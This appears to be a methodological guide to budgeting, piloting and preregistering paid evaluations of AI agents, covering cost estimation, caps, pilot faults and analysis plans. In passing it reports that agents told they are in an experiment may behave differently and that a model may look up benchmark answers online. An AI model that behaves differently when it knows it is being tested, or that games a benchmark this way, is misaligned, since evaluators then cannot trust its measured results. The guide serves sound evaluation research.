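Video2World gives a broader check because each agent attempted each of 222 tasks once, as in our evaluator's batch. Tang and colleagues report the mean and median cost for each agent, and if costs are lognormal, the ratio of the two determines σ. GPT-6 Astra's mean was $6.40 and its median $3.91, which implies a σ of about 1. Claude Fable 5.1 was more expensive but more consistent, with a mean of $14.03 and a median of $12.90, for a σ of about 0.4. The other seven agents fall between these two. These estimates depend on the lognormal assumption, but they suggest that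 0.5 and 1 are both realistic values, and an evaluator with one pilot cannot tell which applies.

### Getting more from pilots

Running several pilots on different tasks improves the estimate most. Repeating one task helps much less, because it averages out only the variation between runs of that task. With the values from Smékal's data, the error in an estimate of average log cost has a standard deviation of about 1.01 after one pilot. Five runs of the same task reduce this to 0.98, and one run on each of five tasks reduces it to 0.45.

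Smékal tested how well a cheap run predicts later costs. Smékal used four of the five tasks to estimate how cost changes with the description and the effort level, then used one or more runs on the fifth task, called probes, to predict its cost in every other setting. With no probe, the typical error was 161%. One probe, costing $0.11, reduced it to 36%, and ten probes reduced it only to 25%. To cover the actual cost in 90% of settings, the evaluator would have to multiply the prediction by 1.9 after one probe and 1.7 after ten.

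This is weak support for a safety factor of 2 after a single pilot, because Smékal's probe and the costs it predicted came from the same task, and the method already had the relative cost of the settings. Our evaluator has to predict the cost of more than a hundred other tasks, which is harder.

Picking pilot tasks at random is probably better than picking ones that look average. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each task would take a programmer, and found only a modest relationship. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Asking the agent is no better. Eight models inspected a task and forecast their own token use, but their forecasts were consistently too low, and the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. For two of the models, the forecast cost more than twice as much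 as the task itself.

Suppose our evaluator runs four more pilots, and the five cost $0.80, $1.50, $2.00, $3.20 and $7.00. The mean is now $2.90, and σ is about 0.8. Five values give only a rough estimate of the spread (σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.3), but they show that expensive runs happen. With the same safety factor, the remaining $485.50 would pay for 83 runs. Our evaluator actually stops after one pilot and keeps the plan for 124 runs.

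Pilots should use the same settings as the real batch. In Smékal's study, raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the average cost from $0.12 to $0.56 a run. Cutting a detailed task description down to a short one raised costs by about 30% on average and by 115% on one task, so the estimate may no longer hold if the evaluator improves the prompt after the pilot. Ideally, each configuration should also have at least one pilot. If A really averages $2, the $500 budget is enough for B to cost up to three times as much, but many of the cost gaps between the agents above are larger.

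Runs with no recorded cost can also distort the estimate. If a run times out, the harness may not log its cost, although the provider still charges for it. Long runs are the most likely to time out, so excluding the unlogged runs makes the average too low, and counting them as free makes it lower still. *RobotWorld* had valid cost records for only 57 of Kimi K3's 84 runs and multiplied their mean cost by 84 to estimate the total, which is reasonable if the missing runs were typical.

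Some teams can afford a pilot large enough to settle most of these questions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), in which agents analyse financial data, reports a pilot of 450 runs that cost $1,558. With a budget of $500, the evaluator has to accept a rough estimate and set a cost cap in case the estimate is far too low.

### How a cost cap works

A cap can apply to a single run or to the whole batch. Either way, the harness keeps a running total and stops at the limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out the requirements for enforcing a cap. The total must include every request the provider bills, exactly once, even if the harness discarded the reply and retried. A harness that checks the total only after each reply can overshoot while tools are running, so it should check again after each tool call.

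Checking the total after each call still lets the last call exceed the cap. At $5 per million fresh input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a call with 100,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens costs $0.70. If ten parallel runs share one cap, ten such calls may be in progress when the total reaches it, and spending could exceed the cap by up to $7.

The harness can reduce the overshoot by also checking before each call. It can estimate the length of the input but not of the reply, so it has to set aside enough for the longest reply it allows. Nabi, Alam and colleagues did this in an experiment with token caps (*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, 2026). Their harness blocked a call if the tokens already used, the projected length of the next input and a reserve of 512 output tokens added up to more than the cap. Because the projection was an estimate, a reply could still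 push the total over the cap. If it did, the run ended and the harness did not grade the program in that reply.

Providers sometimes report usage late, and then neither kind of check works reliably. Tang and colleagues set a threshold of $60 a run, but late reporting let one run reach $61.07. A spending limit set in the provider account is a useful second safeguard because it still works if the harness has a bug, and *SlowLab* (2026) combined such limits with reserves in its own software. Before the batch, the evaluator should find out how quickly the provider's limit takes effect.

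Unknown prices are more dangerous than overshoot. If a model is too new to appear in the harness's price list and the harness treats its price as zero, the total never rises and the cap never stops the run. Joshi recommends showing such a price as unknown and refusing to start a capped run. Harnesses can also miss spending on known models. In Joshi's harness, background calls that check commands or manage memory don't appear in the cost of any task. After the pilot, the evaluator should compare the harness's total with the provider's bill.

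It is also easy to set a cap too low. Nabi and colleagues first derived their caps from the distribution of costs in development runs. For seven of 11 development tasks in one set, the middle cap was too low to cover even the first call. The team replaced the rule through a logged amendment before seeing any confirmatory result. If our evaluator capped every run at $4, 124 runs would cost at most $496 plus overshoot. But about 12% of runs would hit that cap if the true mean is $2 and σ is 1, and about 31% would if the mean is $4. A looser cap on each run, together with a firm cap on the batch, would interrupt fewer runs.

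### How a cap can bias the results

Interrupted runs matter because some would have succeeded. Nabi and colleagues gave an agent the same 136 program-repair tasks with and without a token cap, four times each. It solved 73.5% without the cap and 53.5% with it. The cap was severe, at about 1,500 tokens, while uncapped runs averaged 10,000. But a quarter of the "uncapped" runs hit a much higher safety limit, so the true loss may have been larger. Telling the agent its budget didn't help. It solved 57.9% of tasks when told, and 60.7% when the prompt instead contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

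Smékal's study originally stopped runs after 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of those finished successfully. The 60-turn limit had mostly cut off runs with short task descriptions, because they took more turns, so keeping it would have biased the comparison between descriptions.

The same thing can happen when an evaluator gives every agent an identical limit. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) tested seven models on 60 hardware-design tasks and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens. Three models reached the limit and returned no usable code on as many as 22 tasks. After Bhadra raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, one model went from 28 solved tasks to 43 and from fifth place to first. The limit may not explain the whole jump, because the rerun came eight days later and used a revised program for reading the replies, and the providers could have changed the models.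 But results changed little for models that had never reached the old limit, which suggests that the limit explains much of the jump.

A cap can also favour one method over another. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which compares ways of searching for learning algorithms, set one method's time limit at 7.3 times its median evaluation time, but set the limits for two others at less than twice their medians. It acknowledges that part of the first method's apparent advantage came from this extra time. In our example, if B's runs take longer than A's, a cap will put B at a disadvantage even if B is better at the tasks.

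The result can then depend on how the evaluator scores capped runs. In the earlier case, A completes 28 of its 62 tasks and B completes 38. Suppose the cap stopped two of A's failed runs and 12 of B's.

| Treatment of capped runs | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 28 of 62 (45%) | 38 of 62 (61%) | 16 points |
| Leave them out | 28 of 60 (47%) | 38 of 50 (76%) | 29 points |
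| Count them as successes | 30 of 62 (48%) | 50 of 62 (81%) | 32 points |

The *p*-value is 0.07 if capped runs count as failures and 0.002 if they are excluded. This choice alone can turn an inconclusive comparison into a strong one, so the plan has to specify the rule before the batch begins.

Leaving out runs that reach a limit is usually the worst choice, because they aren't a random sample. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on requests from scientists, 16.1% of runs ended early, most of them because the conversation had outgrown the model's context window. Two of the three lowest-ranked models had more than half their runs cut short, while the top four each had at most 3.9%. Dropping these runs would have raised the weakest models' scores.

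There is more disagreement over whether a capped run counts as a failure. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run stopped by a fixed step limit as censored (its final outcome is unknown), but counts a run as a failure if the agent's output was too malformed to use. The right treatment seems to depend on the question. If the evaluator wants to know which agent completes more tasks within a given budget, a run that exceeds the budget has failed. If the evaluator wants to know which agent is more capable, the outcome of a capped run is unknown, and the evaluator can only calculate a range for the difference between the agents. In the example, B would lead by 13 points if both of A's capped runs and none of B's would have succeeded without the cap, and by 35 points in the opposite case.

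*ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) calculates such a range for the effect of showing agents a longer menu. The limit cut off 411 failed runs with the long menu and 48 with the short one. Even if interrupted runs would have succeeded at the same rate in both groups, the long menu could have lowered success by between 0.3 and 12.3 points.

Whichever rule the plan adopts, the records should distinguish capped runs from ordinary failures so that readers can apply the other rules. *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs* (2026) recommends separate labels for a correct answer, a wrong answer, a run that hit its cap, a run that stopped for another reason, and a run that never started. Our evaluator may need the last label, because a batch cap of $498 would leave about 25 of the 124 tasks without a run if runs average $5. If all of A's runs went first, every missing run would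 be one of B's, so the plan should put the 124 runs in random order.

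## What else should a pilot test, and may its data count?

Besides estimating cost, a pilot is the last easy chance to find out that the harness can't read the agent's answers, the scorer is wrong or the tasks are not hard enough. Evaluators usually change the setup after finding such problems, which is the main reason to exclude pilot results from the confirmatory analysis.

A larger pilot is more likely to expose intermittent faults. If a fault affects a share *q* of runs, the chance that at least one of *n* pilot runs shows it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A single run exposes a fault that occurs every time, but has only a 10% chance of exposing one that affects a tenth of runs. With five runs the chance is 41%, and reaching 95% takes 29 runs.

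### Faults to look for

An output that the harness can't read should show up as an error, but some harnesses turn it into a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote the instructions of a language model grader and kept whichever version came closest to human scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader's replies then lacked the expected format, and the harness silently recorded each one as a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the original grader's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the broken version, and only a human check caught the mistake. In another case, an agent followed its new prompt and gave correct answers as a list, but the scoring script was written for a different structure and crashed. In a pilot, the evaluator should count unreadable outputs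 separately and read some of them.

Scorers can also fail on readable output. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced such a failure in τ-bench. The benchmark's scorer works out the right answer by running a reference solution in the same customer database the agent used, and it did not restore the agent's version afterwards. The first score was unaffected, but Chen's harness scored each run again after the session had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Over 4,320 runs, correcting this lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. A pilot with a dummy agent that does nothing would probably have exposed the fault, because the dummy would have received credit for work it hadn't done.

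The pilot should test the scorer on real agent output, preferably some of it bad. Before any model run, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared its scorer with the official one on a reference program for each of 30 tasks. The two agreed every time, yet 42 runs later had to be rescored. One official test script stopped at the first failure, so most of its tests never ran. In other cases, a test that hung caused the scorer to lose the tests after it. A reference program that passes every test is unlikely to trigger either problem.

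A pilot should also check that the tasks aren't so easy that every agent passes them all or so hard that every agent fails them all, because the comparison then could not distinguish the agents. However, a few runs provide little evidence of this. An agent that passes all five pilot tasks could still have a true success rate as low as 55%.

A pilot should also check the logs, including the exact text sent to the model. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes an earlier project whose software accidentally sent the model the correct answer to each question as part of the conversation. Repeating the experiment could not reveal the mistake because every repeat contained it. An audit found it, using checks that included comparing the number of tokens in each prompt with the number in the intended request.

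Reading the prompts can expose mistakes that don't stop a run from finishing. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested how agents use a limited number of simulated laboratory measurements. After 5,075 campaigns, a review found that some prompts omitted how the agent's final choice would be scored, and that one gave the wrong number of orders per round. Correcting both mistakes made little difference, changing the main measure by less than 1.1 percentage points in five of six comparisons and by 4.6 in the sixth.

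Prompts should not reveal the experiment either, because an agent that knows about it may behave differently. In the token-cap study by Nabi and colleagues, the irrelevant sentence used for comparison told the agent that its task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. Agents with this sentence solved 7.2 percentage points more tasks than capped agents with no added sentence. The team tested only one such wording, so it's unclear whether the mention of an evaluation mattered or whether any extra sentence would have had the same effect.

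### Setup checks and effect estimates

All of these are setup checks, which test whether the evaluation works. Estimating how much better B is than A takes far more data. With five runs per configuration and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 62 percentage points. With 20 runs each, it is about 31 points. A pilot of that size can't show which configuration is better, and it is a poor basis for deciding how large a difference the batch should be able to detect.

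*Acceptance checklist for clinical effectiveness pilot trials* cites reviews which found that medical researchers had also called hypothesis tests "pilot trials", sometimes to make studies that were too small more attractive to publishers.

It helps to write down in advance what the pilot must show. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of how language models reason under uncertainty, required both of its grading methods to run cleanly on at least 90% of responses. It also required its automatic count of reasoning steps to agree with human coding at a kappa of at least 0.7 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The count reached 0.80, but it was compared with a language model's coding instead of a human's, so the study recorded a partial pass.

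A third criterion worked less well. It required one class of questions to produce more disagreement between repeated answers than the others, but the pilot found slightly less (0.37 against 0.40). The study called this result inconclusive and said the criterion needed rewording before the full run. I think the problem was that the criterion was a small effect estimate, so failing it was little evidence about whether the setup worked.

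*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) separated software testing from exploratory work. The team used an engineering pilot, about 5% of the cases, only to check the software and discarded it before the analysis. Exploratory probes, with 50 items per condition, shaped the hypotheses, and the paper acknowledges that this makes its later predictions less novel.

A pilot may also fail outright, as the first one did in a study of how agents hand work to each other. Setting pass marks in advance makes it harder to go ahead despite such a failure.

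### What pilots changed in four studies

Nabi and colleagues tested whether telling an agent its token budget helps. In a pilot with detailed feedback on each attempt, the agent solved 26 of 27 development runs, mostly in a single call. An agent that finishes in one call has no budget to manage, so the experiment could hardly have found an effect. The team cut the feedback to the number of hidden tests passed and halved the number of tokens reserved for each reply, from 1,024 to 512. It also discarded, without looking at them, eight runs started under settings it later replaced. In the confirmatory runs, the uncapped agent no longer solved nearly everything, so a budget could make a difference.

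In Karim and Keon's laboratory simulation, each measurement is noisy, so an agent must choose between testing new candidates and repeating measurements of promising ones. Three of the five models spent most of their budget on repeats. Karim and Keon registered a cap on repeat orders, but in trial runs the agents met it by proposing new names, mostly for candidates that don't work. Because the cap would have reduced repeats without making the agents explore better, Karim and Keon withdrew it before its main run. Giving the agents a list of untried candidates worked better, cutting repeats by 18 to 31 percentage points in the same three models.

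Chen studied whether the language of an agent's instructions and simulated customers affects how often its runs collapse, meaning that its behaviour degenerates partway through. Chen planned to include an agent from another vendor in one experiment, but dropped it under a stopping rule set in advance after it collapsed in none of 120 pilot episodes. Chen still reports this as a deviation, and describes the pilot as a check of direction, not a significance test.

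Dropping the agent halved the size of the experiment, and a treatment can't reduce collapses that don't happen. But it left open whether the findings apply to other vendors' models. Finding 0 collapses in 120, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, is some evidence that they may not. Readers would have had no way to know this if Chen had left the pilot out of the paper.

Xu and Chen study programs that search automatically for better prompts. In their fourth study, they tested whether such a search neglects the rarer of two possible answers when few of its practice questions have that answer. They ran a pilot of 12 searches and used the variation in results between searches to settle on five searches per condition. The pilot's rules barred them from changing the hypotheses based on its output.

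Xu and Chen changed them anyway. They added the hypothesis that a different way of choosing among the prompts a search had already tried would recover more of the rarer answers. At first they required this method to raise balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each of the two answers. They later required only that balanced accuracy not fall by more than five points. They dated and disclosed both changes, made them before registering the main study, and kept the pilot's outputs out of that study.

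In the main study, balanced accuracy rose by an estimated 0.6 to 3.9 points in the four cases tested. Every interval included zero but stayed above minus five points. All four cases would therefore meet the relaxed requirement, but none would meet the original one if it demanded an interval entirely above zero. Xu and Chen draw no formal conclusion from these results because of a separate departure from their plan, but the example still shows why readers need to know what a pilot changed, even when the main test uses fresh data. A better rule would have listed the changes the pilot could lead to, since a ban on all changes was hard to keep.

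### How a review overturned a 15-run pilot

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes in unusual detail a pilot that went wrong. The agent under test looks for security weaknesses in a practice application built to contain them. Before a finding enters the agent's report, a second model checks it against the evidence, and ordinary code acts on the verdict. Moutesidis wanted to know what this verifier stage and three other components contribute.

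The pilot had five arms, one with every component and four that each left one out. Each arm had three runs, and the system carried its state from one run to the next. Moutesidis then scored each run's precision, the share of its reported findings that were real. Every run of the full system scored higher than every run without the verifier, and the first write-up called the comparison "clean".

Moutesidis next had a language model review the pilot, with instructions to break the result. The model first criticised the scoring, which the write-up had presented as expert-level judgement. The scoring used keyword rules written after the runs and fitted to the titles of the findings the runs had produced. Any finding the rules didn't recognise counted as false. In 7 of the 15 runs, the rules rejected a finding that another part of the system had treated as real.

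A second round of grading, in which a model graded the findings without knowing which arm they came from, had seemed to confirm the result. At first, the model saw only a summary of each finding, and it rejected findings whose proof was stored elsewhere. On those grades, the full system came last of the five arms. After Moutesidis supplied the missing evidence, the full system came first, while the verdicts for the arm without the verifier did not change. The verifier therefore seemed to help only after the evidence was repackaged.

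The review also worked out how surprising the clean separation was. Suppose two arms are equally good and each has three runs. There are

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

equally likely ways to divide the six ranks between them. In two of the 20, one arm takes the top three places, so complete separation occurs by chance once in ten comparisons. Five arms can be paired in 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 ways, so chance alone should produce about one complete separation, and the pilot had exactly one.

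If Moutesidis had predicted which arm would win, the chance for that pair would have been 1 in 20, but the pilot had no such prediction. Even 1 in 10 may be too low here, because runs that share state probably resemble each other, which makes separation more likely.

The fourth problem was in the prompt for the arm that left out a component for criticising the agent's reasoning. The agent read in its prompt that it was reproducing "a controlled arm" of an experiment, so any odd result in that arm could have been a reaction to this information.

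The review also corrected a safety count, the number of runs in which agents left a decoy computer alone. The pilot had reported 15 of 15, but one run had no working measurement, so the correct figure was 14 of 14. The logs showed another fault in the arm without memory, where the switch for turning memory off stopped the system from saving new memories but still let it read old ones.

Moutesidis concluded that the pilot was useful for finding defects but provided no evidence for or against any component. The next study had 20 new runs, ten with the verifier and ten without. The runs followed a random order fixed beforehand, and each started from a fresh copy of the application. Moutesidis chose the statistical tests in advance, and the prompts contained no mention of an experiment.

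In this study, the full system removed a median of two findings per run as false before reporting, compared with none without the verifier (*p* = 0.00003). Median precision was 47% with the verifier and 35% without it (*p* = 0.009), although the grader was again a language model and a planned human check is still pending. Precision was also higher with the verifier in the pilot, but there the two groups of runs did not overlap. In this study they did, with the worst run with the verifier at 29% and the best run without it at 48%.

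Another study of 40 runs added a second practice application, on which precision was close to 100% in every arm. Half of the runs therefore contributed nothing to the comparison of precision. A short pilot on the new application might have shown this beforehand.

### Should pilot runs count?

Medical researchers distinguish between two kinds of pilot, as *A review of current practice in the design and assessment* explains. An external pilot is separate from the main trial, which does not use the pilot's data. An internal pilot is the first phase of the main trial, and its data enter the final analysis. Researchers should set the criteria for continuing after an internal pilot in advance.

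*Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* advises against an internal pilot if the treatment or outcomes are likely to change substantively, but says minor changes need not prevent the data from counting. *Does the I-CARE e-learning programme improve primary care physicians’ competence*, the protocol for a trial of online training for Swiss doctors, applies this rule. The trial will invite 500 doctors to a pilot and keep their data only if the pilot leads to no substantial changes.

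By this standard most agent pilots are external. A pilot is most likely to change the prompt, tools, harness and scorer. The first three correspond to the treatment, and the scorer defines the outcome.

Pilot data can also cause bias when the evaluator uses them to choose between options. Suppose an evaluator tries four prompts for B in pilots of ten runs each, keeps the prompt with the most successes, and counts its ten runs towards B's total of 62. If A and all four versions of B have a true success rate of 50%, the best of the four will average 6.6 successes out of ten. Including those runs raises the chance of a false win for B from 2.5% to about 4.4%. The same bias arises when pilot data suggest a hypothesis and the evaluator then includes them in the test of it, because the luck that made the pattern noticeable counts as evidence for the hypothesis.

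The evaluator should exclude every pilot run that could have influenced the plan, unless the plan already included a rule for counting it. If the evaluator decides to count a pilot after seeing later results, as one team studying autonomous research did, they get another chance to pick the more convenient answer.

This rule costs our evaluator little. The single pilot run cost $2 of the $500, and it would add almost nothing to the 124 runs in the batch. The pilot task should also come from outside the 124, since the evaluator may have adjusted the setup to suit that task. Nabi and colleagues separated their tasks before any model ran. In the larger of their two sets, they assigned every sixth task to development, leaving 136 for the confirmatory test.

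Including pilot runs in the final data is safer if the evaluator has looked only at their errors and costs, never at their scores, but errors alone can still give away a result. In the first study by Xu and Chen, two hypotheses concerned unreadable and cut-off answers, so anyone who saw the pilot's error counts could already tell which way those hypotheses would probably go.

### Staged designs

When pilots are expensive, discarding their data can waste much of the budget. A staged design avoids some of this waste by specifying in advance how the first stage can change the second. For example, Vaccaro describes a rule that adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%.

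Our evaluator could have treated the first 20 runs of the batch as such a stage, with rules like these:

| First 20 runs, both configurations together | Next step | Do the 20 runs count? |
|---|---|---|
| At most two unreadable outputs, and 4 to 18 successes | Continue unchanged | Yes |
| Three or more unreadable outputs | Repair the harness and restart | No |
| Fewer than 4 successes, or more than 18 | Restart with easier or harder backup tasks | No |

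The rules use the combined number of successes, so the evaluator can apply them without learning whether A or B is ahead. At $4 a run, a restart would use up $80 and leave enough for 104 runs.

Some staged designs do look at the difference between the groups. *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* shows how to calculate the error rates when the pilot data also enter the final test. Let *x*₁ be the difference found in a pilot with *n*₁ participants per group, and *x*₂ the difference among the *n*₂ per group who follow. The pooled difference is

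*x*ₜ = (*n*₁*x*₁ + *n*₂*x*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

*x*₁ and *x*ₜ are correlated because *x*₁ is part of *x*ₜ. Their correlation is √(*n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)), or 0.40 for ten pilot runs out of 62 per configuration. The study succeeds only if *x*₁ passes a first cutoff and *x*ₜ passes a second, so the chance of a false positive is the probability of passing both when there is no true difference.

This probability can't exceed the chance that *x*ₜ passes its cutoff. A preset rule that only stops unpromising studies therefore doesn't increase false positives, although the studies that continue will tend to overestimate the effect. False positives do increase if the rule also lets the evaluator declare success after the pilot or pick the best of several prompts, so the final test then needs a stricter threshold.

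Researchers can also register a second stage after analysing the first. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of agents in 16 languages, planned 480 runs for its first stage. The team analysed them, registered its hypotheses and then carried out a second stage of 720 planned runs, which can test the hypotheses on new data. But the paper calls the first stage confirmatory for one of its measures, which is hard to reconcile with registering the hypotheses after analysing that stage. The team also removed 26 duplicate runs left over from a pilot.

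*Gubernaut* (2026), which tests a system for regulating simulated emotion in agents, sealed its earlier results before adding a fourth family of models, so the extension could add new results but not edit the old ones. The team had seen the earlier results when it registered the extension, so the decision to extend may have depended on them. Because the first stage has its own timestamp, readers can check whether the conclusion held before the fourth family was added.

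## What must the plan settle before the paid batch starts?

After the pilot, the evaluator can write the final plan. Each entry should be specific enough that a colleague could run the batch from the document alone and reach the same verdict. "Reasonable retries" is too vague, because two careful people could disagree about what is reasonable, and the evaluator might decide what counts after seeing which runs failed.

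Social scientists already write such plans. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from a research network on governance and politics, defines a pre-analysis plan as a declaration of design and analysis that researchers write before the analysis. In a metered evaluation, a plan written just before the analysis could come too late, because the money would already be spent and the choices about models, limits and retries would already have shaped the data. Researchers have to write the plan before the first run of the batch, and it has to set rules for the runs as well as the statistics.

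For the comparison of A and B, the plan could fit on one page, with the longer items in attached files:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does B complete more tasks than A, with one attempt per task and at most $12 per attempt? Prediction: yes |
| Quantity | B's success rate minus A's, in percentage points |
| Tasks | The 124 tasks in the attached list, none of them used for tuning or the pilot |
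| Assignment | 62 tasks to each configuration, by the attached random draw |
| Configurations | Attached files with model identifiers, providers, harness versions, prompts, tools and all settings |
| Runs | One per task, one at a time, in 62 pairs of an A run and a B run, with random order within each pair |
| Limits | 100 steps, one hour or $12 per run, and $498 for the batch. A run that reaches its limit counts as a failure. The harness starts a run only if at least $12 remains |
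| Retries | The harness repeats a failed request up to three times. After that the run ends and counts as a failure. No task gets a second run |
| Exclusions | A script checks each task's site just before the run. If the site is down, the task moves to the end of the batch. If it is down again, the task drops out |
| Scorer | The attached script, version 1.0.0, which reads the final state of the test account |
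| Main test | Two-sided test of two proportions at the 5% level, without continuity correction, and a 95% interval for the difference |
| Decision rule | If *p* is below 0.05, report that the leader completes more tasks. Otherwise report an inconclusive result |
| Stopping | After the last task, when less than $12 remains, or if an agent breaks the access rules. Nobody sees success rates before then |
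| Exploratory work | Success by type of task, cost per completed task, and the main comparison without interrupted runs |
| Access | Test accounts on the listed sites. No purchases, and no messages to outsiders |
| Sites and dates | Three consecutive days, starting within a week of the lock. The harness saves each starting page and the time of each run |
| Model changes | Before the batch, an amendment names any replacement. During it, the evaluator stops and analyses the completed runs |
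| Pilot history | One run, on a task outside the 124, at a cost of $2 |

### Question and tasks

If the plan asked only whether B is "better", the evaluator could compare success rates, steps and costs after the batch and lead with whichever measure favoured B. Even "success rate" is ambiguous when agents get several attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, warns that how evaluators combine attempts affects what they measure. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt completes half its tasks if it gets one attempt at each, but 87.5% if it gets three and the best one counts.

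The plan must list the tasks and state the rule used to select them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting on evaluations, includes a question about whether a registered plan gave the criteria for selecting and excluding tasks in advance. The plan should also record the result of the random assignment of tasks. Otherwise an evaluator who noticed that B had been assigned the harder tasks could repeat the assignment and truthfully call the new one random.

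The tasks used to tune prompts should be separate from those in the final test, and the International Network calls failure to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its guide suggests starting with two to five items for free exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, but describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute sizes usually matter more. With our 124 tasks, this split would leave 25 to 37 for comparing A and B, which is far too few. Our evaluator avoids the problem by tuning on other tasks.

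### Configurations

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template in which researchers give the exact model identifier ("gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4"), the version of the provider's interface, the date of access, the generation settings and the full text of every prompt. For a downloadable model, they also identify the exact weights file and any quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). The International Network adds the provider's name, because companies that serve the same model can differ in context length and quantisation.

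The plan also has to fix the harness, the tools and any memory that carries over between runs. If it leaves any of these open, the evaluator can improve B halfway through, and B's success rate will then be an average over two different agents. It should record default settings too, since a vendor can change a default without changing the model's name, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's reasoning level.

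The UK government's AI Security Institute leaves more open. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the institute preregisters the protocol for tuning prompts and tools but not the final prompts, setup or settings. It often tests models before their release, so it can't tune anything until the developer grants access. That is a good reason to settle these details later, but they are some of the most flexible parts of the study. An evaluator in the same position could add a second lock after the tuning and before the first run on the test tasks. Our evaluator can already use both models, so it needs only one lock.

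### Runs, limits and failures

The plan should schedule A's and B's runs in pairs. If all of A's runs took place on Monday and all of B's on Tuesday, an overnight model update could look like a difference between the agents. Pairing spreads any such change over both agents and keeps the two groups about the same size if the money runs out. The plan should also set the number of simultaneous runs, because an agent whose provider throttles heavy traffic could lose time to delays that the other agent doesn't face. Vaccaro lists request timing and parallel running among the choices that researchers can adjust to suit a hypothesis.

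The limit of $12 per run is deliberately loose. If the spread of costs is at the high end discussed earlier (σ = 1), about 1% of runs would reach the limit with a true mean of $2, and about 5% with a true mean of $4. The harness won't start a run unless at least $12 of the batch budget is left, so the batch limit shouldn't cut off a run in progress. But if runs average $4, the last two or three tasks will never start.

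The plan should specify which errors trigger a retry, how many attempts the harness makes, and whether it repeats a single request or the whole run, because "retry on error" alone leaves all three open. Repeating a request is fairly harmless because the agent hasn't yet seen a reply, but repeating a whole run gives the agent a second chance at the task. Our evaluator therefore doesn't allow whole-run retries, even though a provider's outage may then count against the agent. The comparison that excludes interrupted runs will show whether this affected the result, but it can't replace the main result because the plan labels it exploratory.

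Exclusions need a rule that doesn't depend on how well the agent performed. Our evaluator's check happens before the agent starts, so nobody can use it to remove an inconvenient failure. Refusals and unreadable answers come later and are harder to handle. Vaccaro's template requires a rule for them in advance, since a researcher could exclude them, retry them or treat them as a separate category. Suppose B completes 38 of its 62 tasks and refuses six. Its success rate is 61% if refusals count as failures and 68% if they are excluded. Our plan counts them as failures, because a user would have received nothing.

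Leaving the stopping rule open is a problem even for an honest evaluator. An evaluator might test the difference between A and B after every 25 runs or so and stop as soon as one test is significant. If A and B are equally good, testing five times this way raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Our evaluator can stop early for lack of money or for safety, but never because A or B is ahead.

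### Scoring and the verdict

The scorer needs a version number for the same reason the agents do. The International Network recommends numbering versions of evaluation code in a way that distinguishes bug fixes from design changes, so that evaluators can trace each result to the code that produced it.

If a language model does the grading, Vaccaro's template calls for the plan to state the grader's prompt and version, and a procedure for cases where graders disagree or refuse. The International Network also recommends that evaluators check the grades against human judgements on a representative sample. A hosted grader can change during the batch, just as an agent's model can, so it is safer to store the transcripts and grade them all in one session at the end, in random order and with configuration names removed.

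The plan should name the statistical test, because the choice can change the verdict. In the earlier case, one retry gave B 39 successes to A's 28, for a *p*-value of 0.047. With a continuity correction, a small adjustment for the fact that successes come in whole numbers, the same data give *p* = 0.07. Both versions are respectable, so an evaluator who has not chosen between them in advance can pick the one that gives the preferred result.

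A decision rule can also combine several measurements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, gives an invented example in which a developer raises a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model scores above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks, and another is that safety testers bypass the safeguards at least 40% of the time. Without such a rule, a developer with mixed results could emphasise the reassuring ones.

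A short list is enough for planned exploratory analyses. Leaving it out doesn't weaken the main result, but readers then can't tell whether the evaluator thought of a side question before or after seeing the data.

### What a live service adds

An agent on the open internet can place orders, send messages and change other people's records. If the plan doesn't say what the agent may do, the evaluator will have to decide during the batch whether an agent that emailed a stranger has failed, succeeded or ended the study. A model may also search for a benchmark's answers online, so a success may not be genuine. For this reason the International Network advises evaluators to disable internet access where the test doesn't need it. Our tasks do need it, so the plan lists the permitted sites.

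Saved copies of the starting pages help settle disputes about whether an agent failed or a shop had removed the product. The plan can only give a window of dates, so the actual times have to come from the log. A short window lowers the risk of a change during the batch, but the result then describes only those few days.

The most awkward case is when a provider changes or withdraws a model partway through the batch. If the evaluator substitutes another model for B, B's 62 runs will mix results from two models. If the evaluator stops halfway, each configuration will have about 31 runs, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 36 points or more. The evaluator should therefore check for retirement notices before locking the plan.

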